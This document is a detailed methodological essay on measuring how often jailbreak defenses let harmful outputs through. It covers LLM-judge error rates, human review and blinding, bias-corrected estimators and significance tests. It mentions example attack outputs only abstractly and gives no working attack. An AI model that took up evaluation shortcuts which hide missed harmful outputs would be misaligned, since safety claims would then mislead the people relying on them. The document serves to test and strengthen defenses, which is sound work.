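*AI Security Leaderboard* counts an answer as an event only if it gives usable help. The useless answer therefore doesn't count. The answer with warnings doesn't count either, because anyone could guess that a gate with few staff is easier to get through. It would count, despite its warnings, if it had named a gate that nobody guards after nine o'clock.

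The compliance rule therefore counts both outputs, while the usable-help rule counts neither. This difference can change many verdicts in a real test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that earlier researchers found invented or practically useless instructions in a large fraction of supposed attack successes.

The right rule depends on the claim. A usable-help rule suits a claim about how much harm a defense prevents, but whoever applies it may need expert knowledge to tell working instructions from nonsense. A compliance rule is easier to apply, and it also counts failures that could become dangerous if the developer put the same defense on a more capable model.

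### Why reading only the flags is not enough

Reading the 14 flagged outputs in the 500-prompt comparison would remove any false flags, and repeating the judge's calls would add the fourth disputed case. Neither step would find harmful outputs that the judge misses on every call.

Suppose people also read 100 of B's 497 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If 13 of the 497 were harmful, a random 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence B could still have up to 13 missed events. That is more than four times B's three flagged outputs and exceeds the gap of eight events between the defenses.

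If M harmful outputs are hidden among the unflagged ones and people read a fraction f of them, the chance of finding none is roughly (1 − f)^M. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of three missed events, people must read 63% of the unflagged outputs, or 314 of B's 497. If only one is hidden, they must read 95%. At this size it is often better to read all 1,000 outputs. That takes one reader about 17 hours at a minute each, and less if some are plain refusals, which take much less than a minute.

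The required fraction is the same in a larger test, so reading everything soon becomes too expensive. Evaluators may then be tempted to recheck only the flags. In *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017), the researchers analyse the same shortcut in medicine, where experts recheck only the events that hospital staff report. If the two groups' errors are independent, the combined procedure has these error rates:

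false-positive rate = φ₁ × φ₂

share of events missed = θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂

Here φ₁ and θ₁ are the first assessor's false-positive rate and share of events missed, and φ₂ and θ₂ are the expert's. Rechecking only reported events produces fewer false positives than either assessor alone, but misses at least as many events as the worse of the two. In one of Kahan and colleagues' examples, the experts have a false-positive rate of 1% and miss 1% of events, while the hospital staff have a false-positive rate of 10%. Rechecking only the events staff report is then as good as having the experts assess everything only if the staff miss fewer than about 1% of events. Kahan and colleagues consider it contradictory to trust staff to rule events out but not to identify them.

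Their argument has less force when events are rare. It is about how much errors shrink the gap between two treatments, where missed events and false positives count equally. Their simulations had event rates of 41% to 50%. At a harm rate near 1%, false positives matter more. In the planning case, rejecting all of them while keeping every true positive would cut the number of prompts needed per defense from 21,000 to 5,190.

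But that calculation assumes that the judge misses the same share of harmful outputs from both defenses. If it misses a much larger share of A's, A can look safer than B, and people who read only the flagged outputs won't see the harmful ones that the judge missed.

Kahan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the first assessor forwards everything except definite non-events for review. In a safety test, a filter could set aside outputs that are clearly just refusals, and people could read the rest, including answers that every judge rated safe. They should still check a sample of what the filter set aside. The compromise fails if the filter misclassifies some harmful answers as refusals, for example because they open with an apology.

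### Hiding the defense and the judge's verdict

People who helped build a defense may judge its outputs more leniently if they know which outputs came from it. The best evidence comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, reviewed 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The trials had 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

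Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors in the new-treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. On average, this difference exaggerated the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, by 36% (95% interval 4% to 57%). The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials.

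Changing the assessments of a median of 2.5 patients per trial, about 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias. The 500-prompt comparison has four disputed cases, so a reader who slightly favors one defense could have a similar effect.

Later reviews suggest that blinding matters mainly when outcomes are subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found that lack of blinding had a negligible effect in analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but exaggerated benefits for subjective ones. Its figure for subjective yes-or-no outcomes is the 36% from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so it isn't separate confirmation. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) used comparisons within the same trials and concluded, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits. Labelling the festival answer, with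 its warnings, takes much more judgment than recognising a one-line refusal.

Readers should not see the judge's verdict either. If they do, they may adopt it, and their labels will then make the judge look more accurate than it is. Hiding the verdict only works if the readers also get unflagged outputs, because otherwise they can infer that the judge flagged everything they see. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where a committee reviewed the unblinded assessors' verdicts, partly because such committees often know the first verdict or see only reported events.

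Blinding can also fail when the material being judged reveals its source. The same review excluded trials where the assessors could tell which treatment a patient had received, for example because the ceramic used in it showed up on an X-ray. A defense can leave similar traces, such as a fixed refusal message or safety advice at the end of its outputs. Evaluators can label fixed messages automatically instead of sending them to readers. They can't remove a distinctive style without changing the output, but they can mix both defenses' outputs in random order, use readers who didn't help build either defense, and ask them afterward to guess which defense produced each output. If the guesses are mostly right, the blinding was weak.

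### Two readers and a third

A single reader sometimes skips a paragraph or forgets part of the rule, especially after hundreds of refusals in a row. A second reader catches many of these mistakes if the two work separately, and a third is needed only when they disagree.

Kahan and colleagues simulated trials that would have had 80% power with perfect assessment. With assessors who erred 20% of the time in each direction, power fell to 40%. Having three assessors decide by majority raised power to 56% if their verdicts were weakly correlated (0.10), but power stayed at 40% if the correlation was 0.90. Going from five assessors to seven added less than four percentage points, even with the weak correlation. Extra assessors therefore help much more with careless errors than with a misunderstanding they all share.

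Readers could also discuss each output before deciding. This can improve their verdicts, but a confident member may sway the others, and the group's verdict then provides little more information than one reader's. Readers can avoid much of this problem by labelling separately first and discussing only their disagreements, provided that evaluators keep the original labels.

### When careful readers still disagree

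Some disagreements come from mistakes, which the third reader can correct. For example, it doesn't matter under the compliance rule whether instructions work, so a reader using that rule who labels the ticket-scanner answer harmless because the trick won't work has made a mistake.

Other disagreements remain because the rule allows both labels. One careful reader could place the festival answer with warnings at level 2, "indirect refusal", and another could place it at level 3, and the scale's wording would support either choice. A third reader's vote would produce a majority, but it would only reflect that reader's preference.

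*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways this can happen. An instruction is ambiguous when it doesn't give enough context to infer what the speaker meant, as when someone asks how to open a locked car without saying whose it is. More context would settle a case like this. An instruction is vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as the "significant caveats" in the definition of level 3, and it needs a better definition.

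Evaluators can tell mistakes from open cases by asking each reader to name the part of the rule that supports their label. If only one reader can, the other has probably made a mistake. If both can, the case is open and should stay marked "open". This also discourages readers from marking outputs "open" just because they are difficult.

Forcing raters to choose one label can make agreement figures misleading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where a rater could reasonably give an output more than one label. Suppose a person and a judge both think either label would be acceptable for ten outputs. If the person always picks "harmful" when forced to choose and the judge always picks "harmless", they disagree on all ten even though they understand the outputs the same way. Another judge might match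 the person's choices while having a different view of what is acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. They ran each judge repeatedly in two formats, asking it either to choose a single label or to mark every label that could reasonably apply. They then selected judges by various measures of agreement with people, and checked how well each selected judge decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected on single-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the method that allowed several labels.

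LLM judges differed widely in how they handled disputed cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, judges that had chosen the negative label also considered the positive one reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. In one fluency comparison, the judge that ranked first on an agreement measure misestimated the share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did.

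The existing datasets contained only single-choice human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed how often people would also have accepted the other label. They repeated the analysis for a range of values. When the assumed share was below about 20% to 30%, the best single-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs. The 31% is the largest loss they report, and the tasks did not include answers to jailbreak attacks. The study therefore gives good reason to record open cases, but it doesn't show how much they distort a comparison of harm rates.

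It mainly recommends writing instructions that tell raters what to do when more than one label seems right, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every label they consider reasonable. Evaluators who already have single-choice labels can collect both single-choice and multiple-choice labels for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data.

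In the 500-prompt comparison, suppose that all four disputed cases are open and that the readers confirm every other verdict. A then has eight clear events and three open cases, and B has three clear events and one open case. Reporting the open cases separately shows that A's count could be from 8 to 11 and B's could be 3 or 4, and evaluators can repeat the significance test for each possible pair of counts. If they want to clarify the rule instead, they should do it without knowing which defense would benefit, then apply the new version to all outputs, including those the readers had already agreed on.

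### When a second reading changes little

Adjudication is expensive, and many clinical trials would have reached the same conclusion without it. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, found that for subjective events, committees and hospital assessors produced the same estimates of treatment effects on average. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that adjudication did not substantially change the results of a 4,881-patient trial of drugs to prevent strokes. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (2023) found that hospital investigators and central reviewers differed only slightly on disease progression and not at all on response rates, even though the investigators knew which treatment patients had received. However, only about half of the reports that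 claimed to have used both kinds of assessor gave both results.

Estimates can stay similar even when assessors often disagree, because disagreements that fall about equally on the groups being compared largely cancel out. In a stroke trial described in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025), local and central assessors gave different disability scores to 25.8% of patients, but neither set of scores showed a clear effect for any of the three treatments.

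This reassurance depends on conditions that a safety test may not meet. The stroke-prevention researchers attribute their result to well-controlled masking and training. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues think committees may matter most when hospital assessors know which treatment a patient received and the risk of misclassification is high. An LLM judge's prompt usually doesn't identify the defense that produced an output, but the style that a defense creates can still affect the judge's verdict. Evaluators can't assume that the judge's mistakes cancel out unless people have checked its error rates on both defenses.

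The conclusion from a borderline result is also more likely to depend on who judges the cases. In the 2025 stroke trial, the local scores for one drug gave an odds ratio of 0.73 (95% interval 0.54 to 1.00), at the edge of significance, while the central scores gave 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14). *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (2024) reports that adjudication usually made little difference to the estimated effects, but that it affected the overall interpretation of one trial, PARAGON-HF. The result of that trial was borderline with the committee's verdicts and nominally positive with the hospital investigators' own. It was also positive when experts reviewed the events again under a less stringent rule.

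If one defense had 100 harmful outputs and another had 30, and a check on both found similar judge errors, a full second reading would probably not change which one looks safer. The 500-prompt comparison, with 11 flags against 3 and four disputed cases, is closer to PARAGON-HF than to this example.

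## How to correct the rates with a human-labelled sample

People can read every output in the 500-prompt comparison, but many tests are too large for that. In the planning case, with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, evaluators need about 21,000 prompts per defense. Reading all 42,000 outputs at a minute each would take 700 hours. Evaluators can instead have people label a sample of the outputs and use those labels to correct the judge's rates for the whole test. At low harm rates the sample has to be large, because a small mistake in estimating the judge's error rates can exceed the difference between the defenses.

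### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Evaluators can rearrange the earlier equation for the observed rate to find the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality, usually written as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate.

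In the planning case, J is 0.88. Defense A's observed rate of 2.88% becomes (2.88 − 2.00)/0.88, or 1.00%, and B's observed rate of 2.44% becomes 0.50%. These equal the true rates because the example uses the judge's exact error rates, which evaluators never have.

### How errors in the sample affect the corrected rate

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from the human-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

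variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate on n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. Suppose the judge has labelled 21,000 outputs from A, and people have labelled 100 harmless and 100 harmful outputs.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Standard error in A's corrected rate |
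|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | p(1 − p)/n | 0.13 points |
| False-positive rate | (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ | 1.6 points |
| Sensitivity | θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ | 0.03 points |

Over 99% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, because almost all outputs are harmless. Running more prompts through the judge reduces only the 0.13 points of error that come from the limited number of prompts.

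If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 100 harmless outputs, the estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. A's corrected harm rate would be about 2.9% at the lower end of that interval and an impossible −5.0% at the upper end. The sample is therefore compatible with any harm rate from zero to almost three times the true rate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 12,000 labelled harmless outputs.

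Lee and colleagues turn the variance into a 95% interval with some adjustments for small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the harmless outputs and do the same for the harmful ones, so that a judge with no observed errors doesn't count as perfect. They make a similar adjustment to the observed rate, shift the center of the interval slightly, and cut off values below 0% or above 100%. For this example, the interval runs from 0% to 3.5%. (To compare two defenses, evaluators should subtract the corrected rates before cutting anything off. Otherwise two defenses with negative estimates would both appear to have a rate of exactly zero.)

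In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never did. The lowest nonzero rate they simulated was 5%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is far too wide for comparing strong defenses.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for dividing the human labels, which in the planning case gives about 15 harmless outputs for every harmful one. But the rule uses the observed rate in place of the true rate, and false flags make the observed rate almost three times the true rate. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 46 to 1.

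### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI), and a later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs from A and find 13 harmful ones, a rate of 1.3%. The judge flagged 3.5% of these 1,000 outputs but 2.88% of the rest, so the harm rate is probably higher in the sample than in the whole test. With a λ of 0.31, the corrected rate is 1.3% + 0.31 × (2.88% − 3.5%), or about 1.1%.

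Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate. When the judge has labelled many more outputs than people have, this value is approximately the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. For A these shares are 31% and 0.1%, so a flag should count as about a third of an event.

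As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even when the judge is biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. The figures below assume random samples from each defense and unlimited further verdicts from the judge. The last column gives the number of labels needed to detect the planning-case difference with 80% power.

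| Method | Standard error for A with 1,000 labels | Labels needed per defense |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points | 4,670 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.27 points | 3,570 |
| Original PPI (λ = 1) | 0.45 points | 12,700 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.51 points | 16,300 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than three times as many human labels as using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues anticipate this and give the condition under which their correction beats human labels alone. For example, at a harm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.7%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

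PPI++ saves only about a quarter of the labels because most of the judge's flags are false. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. R² is 27% for A and 16% for B. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, R² would be 81% for A and 74% for B, and PPI++ would need about 1,000 labels per defense.

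A judge that gives graded scores can provide more information than one that only flags. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares Rogan–Gladen with a method that converts scores into expected human labels. With the same number of labels, the score-based method gave intervals about nine times narrower. That test used preferences split almost evenly, so the benefit for rare harms could be very different.

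Evaluators should not correct the rates with the same labels they used to improve the judge's instructions. The judge will make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on new ones, and the intervals will be too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns of overly narrow intervals when data is reused in general.

### Choosing which outputs to label

People learn little from labelling random outputs when 97% are unflagged and almost all of those are harmless. They can get more from the same effort by reading every flagged output and a random sample of the others. Suppose that a planning-case test has 10,000 prompts per defense:

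| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all read by people | 288 | 244 |
| Harmful among them | 90 | 45 |
| Unflagged | 9,712 | 9,756 |
| Harmful among them | 10 | 5 |
| Unflagged outputs in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |

People read about 2,500 outputs in all, which takes 42 hours. They read every output the judge flagged, so the judge's false-positive rate no longer matters, and they only have to estimate how many harmful outputs the judge missed. The sample contains about a tenth of the unflagged outputs, so each harmful output in it counts as about ten. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends the same kind of weighting whenever some outputs are more likely than others to enter the sample.

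The usual approximation gives this design about 85% power, but it is poor here because the sample will contain, on average, only 1 missed event from A and 0.5 from B. If the sample contains none, the standard formula gives zero uncertainty about missed events. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies methods that use a model's predictions to choose what people label, found that intervals for rare events in one dataset contained the true value much less often than they should have.

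An exact limit is safer. If people read 1,000 of B's unflagged outputs and find no harm, then at 95% confidence the judge missed at most about 28 events. B's total could therefore be as high as 73, still below the 90 that people confirmed for A. If people read only 300 of B's unflagged outputs and found no harm, the limit would be about 96 missed events, and B's total could exceed A's confirmed count.

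### When the sample has a different mix of outputs

Lee and colleagues favor Rogan–Gladen even though it is less precise, because it still works when the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of harmful outputs. Evaluators often create this difference on purpose, because a random sample contains few harmful outputs.

Suppose the labelled sample is 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs from an earlier test, and the judge flags 90 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Rogan–Gladen uses only the two error rates from this sample and gives the correct 1% for A. The original PPI formula takes the human rate in the sample (50%), adds the judge's rate for A (2.88%), subtracts the judge's rate in the sample (46%), and gives 6.88%.

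*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, which also depends on how common true events are. Precision is 31% on A's flags but 18% on B's, because B has fewer true events. Using A's precision for both defenses would overestimate B's rate at 0.76%.

Rogan–Gladen is accurate only if the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the test, and selecting outputs by the judge's verdict can make them differ. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from A, about 69 of the flagged ones and nearly all of the unflagged ones will be harmless. Without weighting, the estimated false-positive rate is then about 41% instead of 2%. An attack can cause the same kind of selection. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that when generation stops as soon as one judge signals success, that judge affects which outputs a later judge assesses.

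A judge's error rates can also change with the kind of harm. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of true events in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If evaluators measured its sensitivity on cybersecurity outputs and used that figure to correct the harm rate of a defense that fails mainly on biology, their estimate would be about a quarter too low.

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it is more precise. They prove that, in large samples, its variance is never higher than that of the original PPI, which has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using labels for 10% of the votes, roughly 40 to 50 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. They simulated rates from 10% to 90% and left changes in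 the mix of outputs to future work.

The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen depends mostly on where the labelled outputs come from. If people label a random sample of each defense's outputs from the test itself, the sample has the same mix of outputs as the test, apart from chance differences, and PPI++ is the better method. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from somewhere else, but then evaluators have the least reason to trust that the judge's error rates apply to the test.

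### What cancels when two defenses share error rates

Evaluators could save labels by measuring the judge's errors once and using the results for both defenses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the false-positive rate then cancels from the numerator when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

corrected gap = observed gap / J

In the planning case, the corrected gap is 0.44/0.88, or 0.5 points. The false-positive rate still affects J, but a one-point error in that rate changes the corrected gap by only about 1%. If the defenses share one labelled sample of 100 harmless and 100 harmful outputs, uncertainty about the judge adds a standard error of only 0.02 points to the gap. With a separate sample of that size for each defense, it would add about 2.2 points.

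This gain in precision comes entirely from assuming that the judge treats both defenses alike. If that assumption holds, the shared correction estimates the size of the gap. It can't change which defense looks safer, because it divides the observed gap by a positive number.

If the assumption is false, the correction is biased. Applied to B, with error rates measured on A, Fiedler's formula becomes

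bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (change in false-positive rate)] / J

where θ is B's true rate and the changes are from A to B. If the judge's false-positive rate is 2.0% on A and 2.5% on B, B's corrected rate is about 0.57 points too high, more than the true gap. Dividing by J makes the bias larger when the judge is worse. PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if it also uses one defense's labels for both. Fiedler proves that the only λ that then gives an unbiased result under equal error rates is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

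Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing labels, but sharing may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero.

When harms are rare, the most important error is a difference in the judge's false-positive rates, and ΔJ can miss it. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 2.0% false-positive rate on A, and 90.5% and 2.5% on B. J is 0.88 on both, so ΔJ is zero. But the shared correction gives 1.00% for A and 1.07% for B, which makes B look more harmful than A when it is less harmful. Evaluators should therefore compare the false-positive rates directly. As calculated earlier, reliably telling 2.0% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 harmless outputs per defense, so checking the assumption can require as much labelling as using separate samples.

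*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a cheaper check, which compares corrected scores with reference labels on about 50 to 200 outputs from each system. In its experiment, which used a language model to supply the reference labels, three systems passed and a deliberately unhelpful one failed because its quality scores were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. With 200 labels and a harm rate of 1%, the check could reliably detect only biases of about 1.7 percentage points or more.

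### How a shared sample reversed a comparison

Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J differed by just 0.05 between them, the shared Rogan–Gladen intervals missed the true gap too often, even at moderate values of J. In another set of simulations, J stayed at 0.3 on one model and rose on the other. When it reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the judge's raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate samples remained fairly stable.

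Fiedler then compared two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests answer correctness rather than safety. Fiedler gave the judge each model's reasoning without its final choice, and the judge classified whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels.

For each subject, a random third of the questions served as the labelled sample and the rest as the test. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, given as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

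| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the shared correction put it 33 points lower, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which made Gemma look worse in the raw verdicts. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 then made that gap about 2.6 times as large. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared estimate was also significantly wrong, at −21.8 points.

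J and ΔJ were clear warning signs in biology, where Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero. In mathematics the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. The mathematics case is closer to a comparison of two strong defenses, where the true gap is also small.

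Separate samples avoided the false reversal but didn't always give a useful answer. The Rogan–Gladen interval for biology was more than 110 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its interval with Mistral Large did not contain the true gap. That may be due to chance, because these results all come from one random split of the questions.

Crayton found a similar problem with small separate samples. A prompt that claimed an invented entity existed and asked for a confident answer seemed to produce 11.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Correcting each prompt's rate with 48 labels reduced the gap to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When the reference model labelled all 300 matched pairs of answers, the gap was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton therefore treats correction as a fallback when labelling matched outputs directly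 isn't feasible.

### A rule for choosing

If people can read enough outputs to detect the difference without a judge, they should read them all. In the planning case, that means reading 9,340 outputs, which takes about 156 hours. A large developer may be able to spend that much time on an important decision.

If that is too much, evaluators should label a separate sample of test outputs for each defense, using the same prompts for both. Reading every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones usually gives the most information for the effort. If a random sample already exists, PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan–Gladen. Before labelling, evaluators should estimate how wide the interval for the gap will be. If it will be wider than the difference they care about, the correction won't settle the comparison.

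Evaluators who can't label an adequate separate sample of each model's outputs should leave the rates uncorrected and make a weaker claim. In the planning case, they could report that the judge flagged 2.88% of A's outputs and 2.44% of B's, and that they don't know whether the judge's false-positive rate is the same on both. They should not conclude from those rates that B is safer.

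## Testing the difference with the disputed cases decided both ways

Suppose, as before, that people have read every output in the 500-prompt comparison and settled all but the four disputed cases. If the judge's original verdicts on those four stand, defense A has 11 harmful outputs and B has 3. Evaluators still need to know whether chance could explain the gap, and whether deciding the four cases differently would change the answer.

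### Fisher's test and McNemar's test

Fisher's exact test uses only the totals. The two defenses produced 14 harmful outputs between them. If they were equally safe, each output would be about as likely to come from A as from B, and B would produce three or fewer by chance 2.8% of the time. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold.

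McNemar's test uses only the ten discordant pairs, nine on which A failed and one on which B did. If the defenses were equally safe, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n discordant pairs, of which k are in the smaller group, the exact version of the test gives

p = 2 × (probability of k or fewer heads in n fair coin tosses)

For nine against one, this is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or 0.021, so the difference is significant.

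The two prompts on which both defenses failed account for almost all of the disagreement between the tests. They add two harmful outputs to each defense's total, which makes the totals look more even without showing which defense is safer. If the defenses had never failed on the same prompt, McNemar's test would compare 11 failures by A with 3 by B and give a p-value of 0.057, almost the same as Fisher's. If all of B's failures had been on prompts where A also failed, it would compare 8 with 0 and give 0.008. Readers who see only the totals can't tell which p-value applies.

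McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the defenses disagree, so its p-value doesn't depend on how many they agree on. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, where one method fixes eight of the other's errors and introduces one new error. The gain is 35 percentage points and the exact p-value is 0.039. Eight fixes and one new error among 500 prompts would give the same p-value, but a gain of only 1.4 points.

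Safety researchers already use the exact test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, applied it to two variants of the same attacks, with 100 prompts per condition. Nine of the ten comparisons were significant, but the differences in success rate were large, from 24 to 63 points. In the tenth comparison, neither variant succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there were no discordant pairs to test.

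Both tests treat prompts as independent. If four of the nine prompts on which only A failed were rewordings of one request, it might be fairer to count them as one failure. The comparison would then be six against one, with a p-value of 0.125.

### Three versions of McNemar's test

Many researchers use a large-sample formula instead of the exact calculation:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it to compare ten models on 1,445 prompts. For nine against one, χ² is 6.4 and the p-value is 0.011, about half the exact value. The approximation is poor with few discordant pairs, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* stops using it when there are fewer than 20.

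The exact test is too cautious, which makes it more likely to miss a real difference. With ten discordant pairs, only splits of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone produces one of these 2.1% of the time. Counting 8 to 2 splits as significant too would raise the false positive rate to 10.9%, well above the 5% limit.

A compromise called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value for nine against one from 0.021 to 0.012. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version finds a difference that doesn't exist, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% significance level. The exact test found a false difference 2.0% of the time on average and the mid-p test 3.5%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the large-sample formula's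 did in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against reporting the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples. Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios did not include tests as large as 500 prompts, but mid-p keeps its advantage at that size. If equally safe defenses produce ten discordant pairs on average, the exact test finds a false difference about 2.2% of the time and the mid-p test about 4.1%.

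The choice between the exact and mid-p versions of the test can decide whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, with seven discordant pairs in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Evaluators should therefore choose the version before they see the counts.

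### The 16 resolutions

Evaluators can decide four disputed cases in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Three are outputs from A on prompts where only A failed, and the fourth is an output from B on a prompt where the judge labeled both outputs safe. The p-value depends only on how many of A's three outputs count as harmful and whether B's output does, so the 16 ways give eight different results.

| A's disputed outputs counted as harmful | B's disputed output | Only A fails, only B fails | Resolutions | Gap | Exact p | Mid-p |
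|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | 9, 1 | 1 | 1.6 points | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 2 | Safe | 8, 1 | 3 | 1.4 points | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 1 | Safe | 7, 1 | 3 | 1.2 points | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 0 | Safe | 6, 1 | 1 | 1.0 points | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 3 | Harmful | 9, 2 | 1 | 1.4 points | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 2 | Harmful | 8, 2 | 3 | 1.2 points | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 1 | Harmful | 7, 2 | 3 | 1.0 points | 0.180 | 0.109 |
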